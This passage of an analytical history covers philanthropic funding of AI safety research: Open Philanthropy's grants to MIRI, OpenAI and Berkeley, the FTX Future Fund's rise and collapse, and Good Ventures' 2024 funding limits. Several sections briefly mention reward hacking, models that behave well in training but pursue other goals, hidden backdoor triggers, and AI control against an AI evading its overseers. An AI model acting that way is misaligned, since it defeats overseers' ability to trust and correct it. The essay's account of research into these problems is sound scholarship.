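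The doubts explain much less about MIRI's later decisions. Open Philanthropy's average annual support rose nearly eightfold between the 2016 and 2020 grants, and MIRI could have spent this general support on more theorists. In 2021 an anonymous cryptocurrency donor gave MIRI $15.6 million, almost as much as the $15.9 million that MIRI lists as Open Philanthropy's lifetime total. If a lack of money had been holding back agent foundations, MIRI would probably have expanded it then.

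That gift also provides the best available comparison with researchers beyond the foundation's control. The comparison is imperfect because by 2021 some theorists may have left and students may have chosen other subjects. Open Philanthropy was also paying for much more work on machine learning elsewhere, so agent foundations would have become a smaller part of the field even if nobody had stopped working on it.

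Deep learning gave people a reason to doubt agent foundations regardless of who funded it. Companies were building increasingly capable systems by training large neural networks. Nobody designed these networks' reasoning step by step, and they had no obvious connection to MIRI's idealized agents. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers had put most of Musk's money into other subjects in 2015, before Open Philanthropy evaluated MIRI. Amodei's 2011 warning that a company might change people's ideas about intelligent systems also looks justified in hindsight.

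However, the success of deep learning did not refute MIRI's argument that people need to understand an AI's reasoning to make it safe. Someone who accepted that argument could conclude that opaque neural networks made the missing theory more urgent. Deep learning's success also made a theory less likely to apply to the first powerful systems and left less time to develop one.

MIRI's own loss of confidence best explains when it changed direction. It moved its main effort to engineering in 2017, just as its funding was growing, and gave up on that program after three years. When it turned to communications in 2024, its leaders doubted that any technical research would succeed soon enough. Soares said that the engineering program had largely failed, but MIRI never announced a similar conclusion about agent foundations, its earlier mathematical work.

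These explanations overlap, because the pace of deep learning contributed to MIRI's pessimism. Some of its staff wrote that the systems behind ChatGPT impressed them more than they had expected. The most likely explanation is that Open Philanthropy limited the growth of agent foundations around 2016, while AI progress and MIRI's reaction to it caused most of the later decline.

It is harder to say whether the foundation's own interests affected its judgment. It had no product to sell, but it wanted to bring more AI researchers into safety work, and one of Dewey's objections to agent foundations was that so few of them liked it. That preference would have favored machine learning topics even if agent foundations had been equally promising. The alternative Dewey found most promising, training AI to reason in ways that people approve of, also drew heavily on the ideas of Christiano, one of the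 foundation's advisers. But Christiano was generally the adviser most optimistic about MIRI's work, so rivalry probably did not decide the result.

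## Open Philanthropy as the main funder, 2017 to 2021

MIRI's grants were a small part of Open Philanthropy's spending on AI. The foundation made AI risk a major priority in 2016, and by 2023 it had given $330 million to reduce extreme risks from AI, according to Campos and Schiff. Hardly any other donor gave on that scale. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn finances, made its first grants only in 2019 and later became the second-largest philanthropic funder. The Long-Term Future Fund, started in 2017, gave much smaller sums, often to individuals, and got some of its money from Open Philanthropy.

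### What the yearly totals include

Open Philanthropy's yearly funding for technical AI safety rose from about $1.2 million in 2015 to $81.7 million in 2021. In each of the years below, a single grant substantially affected the year's total.

| Year | Total | Largest AI grant | Share of total |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| 2015 | $1.2 million | Future of Life Institute's open call, $1.2 million | nearly all |
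| 2016 | $6.6 million | Center for Human-Compatible AI, $5.6 million | 85% |
| 2017 | $43.2 million | OpenAI, $30 million | 69% |
| 2021 | $81.7 million | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, $38.9 million | 48%, if included |

The foundation's database lists the full amount of a multi-year grant under the year it was awarded, which makes the 2017 jump look steeper than it was. OpenAI's $30 million grant covered three years. The 2017 total is $23.2 million if only the first $10 million of that grant is counted, and $13.2 million without the grant, which is still twice the 2016 total.

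The 2021 total of $81.7 million probably includes a lot of policy work. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology is a Georgetown University think tank that studies how new technologies affect national and international security. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* records a $55 million grant in January 2019, and Open Philanthropy added $38.9 million in August 2021. It files both grants under "potential risks from advanced AI", the same heading as its technical grants. Three of the main technical items for 2021 (a renewal for the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the money for Redwood Research and that year's doctoral fellowships) add up to only $22.4 million, so the total is hard to reach without counting the think tank.

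Without the August grant, the 2021 total is $42.8 million. Technical spending may have been lower still, because the think tank had also received a grant that January, but it was probably around three times the 2017 figure excluding OpenAI. The foundation's technical program therefore grew quickly, but much less than the headline totals did.

### The OpenAI grant

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that aimed to build safe AI and spread its benefits widely, and most of its work went into making AI more capable. It asked Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and the foundation instead proposed $10 million a year in general support for three years and a seat on OpenAI's board for Karnofsky, by then the foundation's executive director.

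Open Philanthropy (2017) said it expected most of the benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI and less from the money. Karnofsky and one other board member would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to press for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems, and good basic research.

The argument for the OpenAI grant depended on a guess about when AI would transform the world. If that happened within about 20 years, the organizations building it would have far more influence over the outcome than groups that only studied the risks. Open Philanthropy thought OpenAI and DeepMind were the two leading candidates to build it. It also doubted that anyone could plan well for events ten or more years away, so it preferred to be in a position to respond to many possible futures rather than bet on one line of research. It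 worried less than usual about the size of the grant because OpenAI had other large donors, which was less true of Open Philanthropy's other AI grantees.

Open Philanthropy had earlier disagreed with OpenAI about strategy. At its launch, OpenAI had emphasized distributing AI broadly, while Open Philanthropy thought keeping some breakthroughs secure might be safer. By 2017 OpenAI had moved closer to that view, and Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement. It still expected some disagreements in the future, and considered the different starting assumptions a reason to work together.

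Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI was for general support, so OpenAI could spend it on any of its work, including making AI more capable. Counting the full amount as safety research funding overstates what the field received.

The grant probably had a modest effect on OpenAI's research topics, because its safety researchers had chosen their direction before Karnofsky joined the board. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei, Christiano and others, set out a program of practical safety experiments in 2016. A well-known paper on training AI from human preferences, with Christiano as lead author, appeared in June 2017, too soon after the March grant for the money to have influenced it much.

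Critics inside the AI safety community make the more serious charge that the grant helped OpenAI speed up AI progress and so increased the danger. Campos and Schiff report Moskovitz's answer that OpenAI would otherwise have raised the money a little earlier or from someone else. In the online discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a defender of the grant argues that without it, OpenAI would probably have raised its next round and created its for-profit company sooner than it did in 2019, or the founding donors would have given more.

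Another participant in the discussion doubted this and compared advanced AI research to drawing balls from an urn. Suppose each draw costs $1 million and has a 1 percent chance of producing an impressive model. Then $30 million buys 30 draws, and the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 percent. But OpenAI's founding donors had pledged up to $1 billion. If OpenAI could have spent all of that, it could already afford 1,000 draws and was almost certain to succeed, so another 30 would have made almost no difference. The disagreement therefore depends partly on how much of the pledged money was available. The defender rejected the analogy anyway, having seen investors on the board of Vicarious, another AI lab, pay for an exciting story and modest progress along the way.

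If OpenAI hardly needed the money, though, the grant gave Open Philanthropy little power to make demands. The defender described the offer of a board seat as a friendly invitation that the foundation could have declined, and wrote that Karnofsky used the seat for "holding space for safety and governance concerns". That is a vague description of what the foundation had called the main benefit of its largest AI safety grant until then. But a board member's private advice leaves few traces, and legal duties may limit what anyone can say about it. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest, because his wife, Daniela Amodei, had helped found the rival company Anthropic.

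### What the other large grants paid people to study

In August 2016 Open Philanthropy gave the University of California, Berkeley, $5.56 million over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI, led by Stuart Russell, co-author of one of the most widely used AI textbooks. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI 2016* lists topics the center might study, including inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine observes people's behavior to work out what they want, and how to give an AI a goal that includes words nobody has fully defined, such as "health". The researchers also planned to study how to learn from people whose choices are inconsistent.

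Russell already had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from DARPA, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation. That was enough for a research group but not for a new center, which he expected to cost $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year. Open Philanthropy's funding, which averaged $1.1 million a year, would cover 56 to 74 percent of that. Open Philanthropy knew of no other donor likely to give a substantial sum soon. Russell had applied for an NSF grant of $7 million to $10 million, but Open Philanthropy decided not to wait for the result.

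The grant clearly affected when the center opened and how large it was. It affected the research topics less, since a Berkeley group had won money for similar work in the Future of Life Institute's call for proposals a year earlier. In 2021 Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $11.96 million over another five years, more than doubling the yearly average.

The doctoral fellowships gave researchers even more freedom to choose their topics. According to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class*, the seven fellows had "a broad mandate" to decide which research would be most valuable. Ruth Fong studied what happens inside neural networks, and Felix Berkenkamp worked on robots that learn safely. But Noam Brown built programs that play poker, and Jon Gauthier modeled how people learn language. The foundation selected students partly for their interest in AI's long-term, large-scale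 effects, so their outlook mattered more than their topic.

Open Philanthropy chose 29 fellows in the four classes from 2018 to 2021, at an expected cost of about $6.9 million. The first class drew more than 180 applicants. In 2021 there were 397, and Open Philanthropy chose four. The competition may also have influenced applicants it did not fund, because it gave hundreds of students a reason to consider how their work related to the long-term effects of AI, or at least to claim that they had.

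The 2021 request for proposals was much more specific. Beckstead and Bergal, who wrote its introduction for Open Philanthropy, said that it concerned futures in which people build advanced AI from large neural networks. Their worry was that people might train these networks with human ratings that turned out to be inadequate, and that a network might behave well in training but pursue something undesirable elsewhere. Applicants could propose work in four directions:

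- Measuring and forecasting risks meant looking for failures such as reward hacking, where a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted, and asking how such failures change as models improve.
- Enhancing human feedback meant scalable oversight of tasks that people find difficult or expensive to judge.
- Interpretability projects could match small structures inside a network to algorithms that people understand, or study single neurons that respond to several unrelated things.
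- Work on truthful and honest AI would try to build models that avoid false statements and accurately report what they believe, without performing worse on standard tests.

Researchers could ask for up to $1 million over two years, and the foundation offered to pay for access to OpenAI's larger models. It required a three-page progress report every six months, which was much less demanding than the public demonstrations that had dominated DARPA's land vehicle program. It did not plan to renew the grants, but said it might invite the best grantees to apply for more funding.

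Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists awards of about $14.5 million to 24 recipients in April 2022. Seven recipients worked on human feedback, seven on truthful AI, six on interpretability and only two on measuring and forecasting risks. The other two worked outside these four research directions. Open Philanthropy later raised the total to $15.7 million and added at least one more recipient.

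The winners' earlier careers suggest that the call mostly selected people already working on its topics. Fong, now at Princeton, won an interpretability grant four years after joining the first fellowship class with the same interest. Interpretability was also growing before the awards, with the number of papers on the inner mechanisms of neural networks roughly doubling between 2020 and 2021. This fits Myers's results for medical researchers. Selection can still change a field, because a foundation can support someone as a student and again as a professor, as happened with Fong, while a student with other interests has to find money elsewhere at both stages.

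The call's list of directions also left little room for proposals from researchers who thought that large neural networks were the wrong foundation for safe AI. The foundation could defend this restriction on the evidence, since these networks were improving quickly and its advisers had doubted for years that agent foundations would help with them. The restriction also matched those advisers' own research. Campos and Schiff describe Karnofsky, Amodei and Christiano as the main representatives of a view that became influential after 2015, that AI would improve gradually and researchers could learn to make it safe by experimenting on real systems. Because the evidence and the funder's preferences both favored the restriction, the interest test can't separate their effects here.

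In 2021, Open Philanthropy gave four general-support grants totaling $9.42 million to Redwood Research, then a new nonprofit working on alignment. Nick Beckstead was the staff member responsible for these grants and for the Berkeley center's renewal, and he co-wrote the introduction to the request for proposals. Those three commitments were worth about $36 million. The field depended on the judgment of a very small staff at one foundation.

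### Field-building as a channel of influence

Field-building means paying for the things a research community needs, such as training, meetings, career advice and institutions. When Open Philanthropy explained its OpenAI grant, it wrote that much of its other AI work aimed to build a field and culture able to respond to many possible futures, and that it prioritized this over any particular line of research. It had chosen to fund an academic center at Berkeley partly because its study of earlier philanthropy suggested that successful attempts to build fields often included new centers. It also funded field-building in AI policy, where its *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* mentions scholarships and advice on policy careers.

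A funder can influence newcomers this way without assigning anyone a topic, as in Navy oceanography. Ahmed and colleagues examine this process in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024). An epistemic culture is the habits and shared values a group uses to decide what it knows. The study qualitatively analyzes four places where AI safety's culture develops: online forums together with career advising, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

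Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* (Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of AI), and finds online forums about AI and humanity's future. Following career advice, the student joins a technology company, builds language models, and reads safety papers posted on the same forums. Donors may have paid for the campus group, the advice and the papers, although no donor tells the student what to study.

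The study concludes that several overlapping communities, including effective altruism and people concerned about human extinction, have merged into one. Their community-building and research reinforce each other. For example, a forecast that powerful AI will arrive soon makes a safety career look urgent, and the people who choose that career then produce more research and forecasts. Members have also spread into companies, universities and policy organizations, which gives their ideas influence well outside the community.

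This account of how the community reproduces itself is convincing, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of funding. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to study parallel communities such as AI ethics in depth. Other young fields also have conferences, mentors and informal ways of deciding who is worth listening to, so showing that AI safety is unusual would require a comparison. The shared beliefs could also have come before the money. MIRI's founders and their readers had formed a community with distinctive ideas long before Open Philanthropy had an AI program. Ahmed and colleagues emphasize the large sums that entered the field in 2022, but most of the practices they describe already existed by then.

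The money's effect on the community's size is easier to establish. Campos and Schiff list training, conferences, internships, independent researchers and new organizations among the things Open Philanthropy paid for, and argue that funding them let it express its strategic preferences. Whether this was coordination depends on how much disagreement the new institutions allowed. The fellowship's early classes included research on poker and human language as well as neural networks, so it was hardly teaching a single doctrine, though the 2021 call left less room for variety.

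### The split between safety and ethics

AI ethics researchers study problems such as discrimination, surveillance, opaque decisions and the concentration of power. They share safety researchers' concerns about privacy, manipulation and accountability, but the two groups often work separately and sometimes see each other as rivals.

In *Mind the Gap!* (2025), Roytburg and Miller measured the separation between AI safety and AI ethics research by analyzing co-authorship in 6,442 papers from twelve major machine learning and language processing conferences, published between 2020 and 2025. More than 80 percent of collaborations stayed within one field. About 5 percent of papers accounted for more than 85 percent of the links between the two, so contact between the fields depends on a small number of people.

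How surprising the 80 percent figure is depends on the relative size of the groups. If a share *p* of authors work on safety and everyone else works on ethics, and authors choose partners at random, then the expected share of collaborations within a group is:

p² + (1 − p)²

If authors chose collaborators at random, 50 percent of collaborations would be within a group if the two groups were equal in size, and 68 percent if one group had 80 percent of the authors. The second figure is much closer to the observed 80 percent. Some separation is also normal, since people tend to write with others who share their methods. It is therefore more striking that so few papers connect the two groups.

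Funding could have widened the gap between researchers who study long-term risks from AI and those who study its present harms. Open Philanthropy made grants in a category for potential risks from advanced AI, and chose fellows for their interest in long-term effects. A student who wanted to study racial bias in today's lending software would have had a weak application. Researchers who never share a grant, a workshop or an office have fewer chances to write a paper together.

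However, the groups had separate origins, and their differences predate Open Philanthropy's money. Campos and Schiff trace AI ethics to older work on the ethics of engineering, computing and robots, while the safety community grew out of transhumanism (the belief that technology could greatly improve or transform people) and online discussions of rationality. Roytburg and Miller's data begin in 2020, several years after Open Philanthropy's large grants started, so they can't show whether the gap grew when the grants arrived.

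The 2021 call also complicates the explanation, because many of its winners were university researchers in language processing, a field where ethics researchers publish too. Safety and ethics researchers also share an interest in truthful chatbots. Comparing these grantees with similar researchers who had no safety funding would be a good test of funding's effect. If the grantees wrote fewer papers with ethics researchers after receiving their grants, that would suggest funding contributed more to the division between the two groups. On present evidence, funding probably helped preserve the division, which mostly had other causes.

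### Personal ties between grantmakers and grantees

The OpenAI grant involved unusually close relationships. Amodei and Christiano worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy on technical matters, and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. Open Philanthropy published all of this with the grant. Outsiders could therefore consider these relationships when judging the decision, but they could not tell whether the foundation would have made the same grant to strangers.

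A critic within the effective altruism movement later made a broader complaint about the foundation's technical alignment grants. The critic listed organizations that had received substantial money over two years and noted that all were in the San Francisco Bay Area. They wrote that close connections with Open Philanthropy's staff seemed "almost necessary" for funding, and that living in the area seemed to be a must. Because nobody could easily prove which alignment research worked, grantmakers trusted people they already knew. The critic suggested letting more people make grants and publishing what share of the money went to organizations whose leaders had intimate relationships with grantmakers.

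A published reply pointed out that the list covered only some of the grantees, and explained the clustering differently. It argued that people who care about AI safety tend to move to Berkeley to be near their colleagues, because they expect to work better together. They then share offices and go to the same parties, and some of them date grantmakers. If Open Philanthropy refused every grant that might involve a conflict of interest, the reply argued, its staff would have almost nobody left to date in their social circle. The reply also questioned whether adding more grantmakers would help, since the new ones might well be people already receiving grants.

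Both explanations could be true. The critic is wrong that Bay Area residence was a requirement, as the 2021 call shows. Of the 24 recipients on the first list, 20 had a named institution, and only three of those were in the Bay Area (two at Stanford and one at Berkeley). The others were in places such as Toronto, Montreal, Texas and New York. But most of those grants supported professors with long publication records, whom a stranger could evaluate. A new organization asking for general support has little work to show, so a grantmaker has to rely more on their opinion of its founders. Personal ties would matter most in those cases, and general-support grants could be very large.

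Knowing applicants personally does help in assessing them. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, says that it is much easier to assess someone familiar than "a random person from the internet". Transformer, an AI publication that names Coefficient Giving as its main funder, still warns that a small social circle can mistake agreement for truth. Its main example is interpretability. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in one branch of it misguided and blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and "associated grantmakers".

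Academics outside that circle also joined the surge. In 2024, two of them, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, gave less flattering reasons than the promise of the research: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

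## What happened when donors withdrew, 2022 to 2024

For nine months in 2022, AI safety seemed to have a second very large donor. Sam Bankman-Fried ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and his fortune was estimated at $24 billion earlier that year (cited in Gamboa, 2022). His foundation opened the FTX Future Fund in February, and FTX went bankrupt in November. In 2024 Good Ventures, which still supplied most of the field's philanthropic money, announced that it would stop funding certain subjects. Neither donor withdrew because the research had gone badly, so both cases are close to experiments on how much the research depended on its donors.

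### How much the Future Fund gave

The Future Fund made grants to improve humanity's long-term prospects in about ten areas, including AI. It planned to give at least $100 million in its first year and possibly up to $1 billion, according to Fortune (2022). Its team included Nick Beckstead, who had handled several of Open Philanthropy's large AI safety grants, so both funders relied partly on the same person's judgment.

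People usually quote $160 million for the fund's giving, which Fortune reports as the total awarded by September 1, 2022. In the online discussion *How can I access information about FTX Fund grants* (2022), a participant added up the fund's public lists and got about $100 million, so more than a third of the commitments apparently had no published recipient. Gamboa's figure of $190 million covers the whole FTX Foundation and related nonprofits.

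ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022) adds more than $50 million from outside grantmakers to the $160 million. This probably counts some money twice. In June the fund's total, including the outside grantmakers' awards, was $132 million, and it expected to grant another $25 million soon, which would bring the total to $157 million, close to the $160 million figure.

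All these figures include money the fund had promised but not paid, because it was paying many grants in installments and collapsed before it finished. Shortly before the collapse, the FTX Foundation said that $90 million had gone through the Future Fund, which may be closer to what grantees received.

Estimates for AI safety vary just as much. A report by the FTX Future Fund in June lists 76 AI grants worth $20 million, or 15 percent of its total. A later count includes $18.7 million in AI safety grants to named recipients between February and August, while another estimate for the same months is about $32 million. The higher figure is meant to cover the whole program and may include grants that the fund never paid. The totals also depend on which grants count as AI safety. Someone could reasonably leave out the fund's $5 million grant to Ought, a nonprofit building a research assistant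 out of language models, or its $1 million grant for policy work on both AI and skilled immigration.

At that pace, AI safety would have received between $37 million and $64 million over a full year, roughly matching or exceeding Open Philanthropy's technical program in 2021. FTX also invested $500 million in Anthropic, but none of these totals includes that investment.

### Regrantors, an open call and prizes

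The FTX Future Fund's main experiment was regranting, which meant giving other people a budget and letting them choose the grants. The fund started with 21 part-time "regrantors", whose budgets typically ranged from $250,000 to a few million dollars. By June there were more than 100, some with as little as $100,000. When a regrantor recommended a grant, the staff checked it mainly for possible harms and conflicts of interest, and usually approved it within 72 hours. The fund paid regrantors for the amount and quality of their grantmaking, based partly on whether it later supported the same projects.

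It also held an open call for three weeks, which drew more than 1,700 applications. The staff chose the remaining grants on their own initiative. These were the results by June (the fund rounded its figures, so they don't add up exactly):

| How the fund chose | All grants | Total | AI grants | Total for AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Regrantors | 168 | $31 million | 60 | $11 million |
| Open call | 69 | $26 million | 15 | $5 million |
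| Staff | 25 | $73 million | 1 | $5 million |
| All | 262 | $132 million | 76 | $20 million |

AI got about 35 percent of the regrantors' money but only 7 percent of the money that staff gave on their own initiative. Without the $5 million regrant to Ought, AI's share of the regrantors' money would still have been about 23 percent. Who chose the grants therefore seems to have affected which topics got funded, even though the money had a single source. But the staff may have deliberately left AI to the regrantors or to Open Philanthropy, in which case the difference is weak evidence of how important they thought AI was.

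Regrantors mostly helped by finding people. The fund had not known about most of the projects they proposed, but it would probably have been happy to make about 80 percent of the regrants, by value, itself. The open call was more disappointing because the fund had hoped to attract founders from outside the field, and most of the interesting applications came from effective altruists or people already working on the fund's subjects. The three-week deadline probably contributed to this.

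One exception was Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, who won $1.5 million to work on alignment theory with students and collaborators. A regrantor provided $200,000 to employ a mathematician to work on agent foundations, the kind of research that Open Philanthropy had declined to expand in 2016. Other grants paid for a new survey of experts on when AI would outperform people, and for more than 20 students to do summer research, mostly in AI safety.

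Most of the Future Fund's larger AI grants, however, supported topics that Open Philanthropy already liked. Ought, for example, wanted people to supervise the steps of an AI's reasoning. Gabriel Recchia, at Cambridge, received $380,000 to train language models to find flaws in other models' arguments and to test whether this helped non-experts judge them. The Future Fund diversified the recipients of funding more than the research topics.

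The fund was still drafting its own prizes in June, but regrantors had already paid for several contests. One offered $250,000 for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Another offered $50,000 for ways to detect hidden triggers that make a neural network suddenly change its behavior. Prizes let a donor reward strangers without guessing who will succeed, but they don't pay anyone's salary during the work.

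### Bankruptcy and clawbacks

The fund's staff resigned on November 10 (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). In an open letter, they wrote that they were "devastated" that many committed grants would probably go unpaid. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from customers, and a jury later convicted him.

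Some university researchers never got the money they expected. Others tried to return their grants before anyone could order them to, according to a Reuters report summarized by the American Bankruptcy Institute. The collapse was worse than an ordinary withdrawal because grantees could owe money they had already spent.

FTX's bankruptcy estate collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court. That total covers donations from the whole FTX group, not only the Future Fund. Payments from the last three months before the bankruptcy were the most likely to be reclaimed, but older ones were also at risk. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several of the effective altruism movement's main organizations, agreed to pay $26.8 million, which Robinson describes as everything it had received. Its British arm's share was about $4.2 million, according to a Charity Commission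 statement that Habryka quotes.

The estate's lawyers concluded that recovering the smallest gifts would cost more than it was worth, though some people with grants under $50,000 still got letters asking for the money back. In June, 119 of the fund's 262 grants had been below that size, totaling only $2 million. The repayments therefore came mainly from institutions, especially those that recruit and train people. Students and independent researchers probably suffered more from having nowhere to apply for their next grant than from demands for repayment.

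### Who replaced the money

Open Philanthropy invited applications from Future Fund grantees working on AI risk, biosecurity or building the community around those causes. Grantees could apply if they had never been paid, or if they wanted to set their grants aside for FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy also offered to forward applications to other large donors.

The grants that Open Philanthropy labeled as replacements were small. It gave $753,162 to help individual grantees with career transitions and $350,000 over three years to Tom Goldstein at the University of Maryland for research on how neural networks generalize. It recorded its rescue grants to organizations separately, so the full amount was larger. But the rescue also returned the choice of projects to Open Philanthropy, the field's dominant donor before FTX arrived.

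Open Philanthropy also had less money to give. In November 2022 it paused new funding for long-term causes because FTX had collapsed and Meta's stock had fallen, according to the Longterm Wiki. To set a new standard for grants, it ranked nearly all those it had made in the previous 18 months and estimated what it could afford to spend each year for the next 20 to 50 years. It then resumed funding with a higher standard. The two donors' fortunes, one from technology and the other from cryptocurrency, had shrunk in the same year, so having two donors had protected the field less than it seemed to.

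The Long-Term Future Fund was also short of money. EA Funds' *April 2023* (2023) explains that the fund had put on hold roughly the bottom 40 percent of the grants it considered good enough to fund. The fund had received about 45 percent of its 2022 money from Open Philanthropy and wanted to become more independent. To help, Open Philanthropy offered two dollars for every dollar from small donors, up to $3.5 million, so two-thirds of this new money would still come from Open Philanthropy until the match ran out.

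Jaan Tallinn provided the largest visible increase. His Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $30 million to AI safety in 2023, more than half of its total giving to the field since 2019. That roughly matched the higher estimate for the Future Fund and was about two-thirds of the $46 million Open Philanthropy gave. Tallinn might have given more anyway, because ChatGPT came out the month FTX collapsed and drew much more attention to AI risk. His money also went to different people. His fund's average grant was about $274,000 and often went to an established organization, while the median grant from the Long-Term Future Fund was about $25,000.

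Research that had another funder generally survived. Redwood Research got $6.6 million from FTX in July 2022, but Open Philanthropy gave it $10.7 million that year and $5.3 million in 2023. That year Redwood set out a research agenda on AI control, which means limiting the damage an AI could do even if it were trying to evade its overseers. Research on training with human feedback grew from about 25 papers in 2021 to almost 1,800 in 2025 because companies had made it a standard method.

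The clearest loss was regranting on this scale. The fund had set aside more than $100 million for a trial ending in the autumn, but within weeks of that date the fund no longer existed and could not act on the results. Agent foundations also lost one of its few new sources of money, though the named grants were too small for their loss to explain much of its decline.

The collapse suggests that the Future Fund had not become essential to most established AI safety research. It is weaker evidence about the effects a longer-lived sponsor could have, because hardly anyone had time to build a career around nine months of FTX money. American physicists, by contrast, had spent years training for jobs that disappeared around 1970.

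### What Good Ventures stopped funding

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding several subjects, which it did not name, and would not enter new causes for now. The subjects it was dropping made up less than 5 percent of its yearly giving and less than 10 percent of any one program. Good Ventures said that it had expanded too quickly and that its leaders wanted to concentrate on subjects they believed in more strongly and had time to follow. It also said that the decision was its own, not that of Open Philanthropy's staff, and did not reflect the value of the grantees' work.

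Good Ventures was giving roughly $600 million a year, so 5 percent was at most $30 million across all its causes. Some of that money supported wild animal, insect and shrimp welfare. The AI work it limited included some right-of-center policy advocacy, broad research on humanity's future, and parts of the online rationality community.

Good Ventures also ruled out research on digital minds, which asks whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, described this as a new area its staff had wanted to explore, so Good Ventures was mostly preventing a program from starting. This kind of refusal is harder to study than a cancellation because it leaves no abandoned projects to count.

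The FTX collapse probably contributed to the decision. Dustin Moskovitz wrote that FTX's arrival had made it feel as though more donors were coming, and that he became fixated on the lack of them once it was gone. He also found that outsiders now saw him as a follower of Bankman-Fried's worldview. Without FTX as another major donor, he was more exposed to blame for whatever the movement did.

### The dispute over reputation

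Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, which operates LessWrong, the main online forum of the rationality community. He thought "limited capacity" was a euphemism and argued that Moskovitz and Tuna were avoiding work that might damage their public reputations or that seemed "weird" enough to harm them in other ways. He had an interest in the outcome but also direct experience of the change, since Lightcone had received $2 million from the Future Fund and had then lost Open Philanthropy's support for everything except LessWrong.

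Moskovitz at first called this description basically right, then withdrew the comment because readers took it to be only about publicity. He wrote that energy, attention and political influence were scarcer for him than money. He also felt responsible for what his grants made possible, and did not want to discover that he had paid for an event that gave a platform to someone he loathed. He accepted that his decisions had discouraged people from speaking or applying, but said he had not intended this.

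Some people suggested that Good Ventures give a permanent endowment to an independent grantmaker, so that nobody could blame Moskovitz for its choices. He had once proposed this himself, but his team persuaded him that it wouldn't work. Many people in San Francisco believed he supported Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney. Moskovitz hadn't voted for Boudin, and his only connection was a 2019 grant, for unrelated work, to a group that backed Boudin in later years. The example is good evidence that a donor can't easily avoid blame by giving the money away. An endowment would still have made the research less dependent on him, as Habryka pointed out.

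Moskovitz and Habryka disagreed about how digital minds research would affect AI safety. Moskovitz thought it encouraged people to believe that AI becomes dangerous only if it becomes conscious, as in the *Terminator* films. Habryka thought that a movement trying to control these minds had to ask whether they matter morally, and that openness to strange questions had attracted other donors and some of the movement's best people. The research may also be directly relevant to safety. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued that learning what AI systems want might let people make deals with them, for example by paying a misaligned AI to reveal itself. Wei Dai, another participant in the debate, doubted that an AI would believe such an offer.

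The evidence about reputation is mixed. Another participant pointed out that most of the recent bad press had been about subjects Good Ventures would keep funding, such as AI risk itself. Moskovitz replied that there would still be bad press, but he preferred less of it. If he was right that digital minds research made it harder to win support for AI safety, refusing to fund it could have helped the field. But Good Ventures had not learned anything new that made the research less promising, and said so. The sponsor's limits explain this change in funding better than new evidence does, so this is one of the few AI safety decisions for which the interest test gives a fairly clear answer.

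### Muehlhauser's replies

Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's former director, was by then running Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy program. Late in 2024 he responded to claims that the foundation would not support anything even slightly right of center. He confirmed that Good Ventures had decided not to fund some right-of-center AI policy advocacy, but said that the restrictions were fuzzy and much narrower than critics believed. Good Ventures still supported programs whose members worked with Republicans. Open Philanthropy also sent right-of-center proposals to other donors. Muehlhauser said that millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available for good proposals, but he lacked proposals to fund.

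Habryka answered that there were few proposals partly because Good Ventures had discouraged people. Both accounts predict the same shortage. A list of rejected applications could not distinguish between them, because the people Habryka had in mind would never have applied. Comparing how many conservative policy groups started before and after the limits became known would provide better evidence.

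Habryka and Muehlhauser also disagreed about how much other donors mattered. Habryka estimated that Good Ventures supplied about 95 percent of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. If Good Ventures gave $600 million, its share would fall below 95 percent only if other donors gave more than about $32 million. For one project with substantial outside money, Habryka credited Open Philanthropy with attracting about $10 million a year, less than 2 percent of the total. Muehlhauser rejected the 95 percent figure, particularly for his own team. Habryka agreed that the share could be much lower in AI governance, so both may have been right, Habryka about the foundation as a whole and Muehlhauser about AI policy.

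Muehlhauser also pointed to Open Philanthropy staff and grantees who had publicly criticized AI companies, though his list mistakenly included writers at a publication the foundation had never funded. His examples are good evidence against a general ban on controversial opinions, but they don't resolve Habryka's narrower worry that someone could lose a grant for criticizing Moskovitz or Good Ventures.

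Berger conceded more than Muehlhauser did. When Habryka said the staff could no longer make a "non-trivial" part of their most valuable grants, Berger accepted "non-trivial" but thought that calling the change "huge" was a matter of judgment.

### How quickly others filled the gaps

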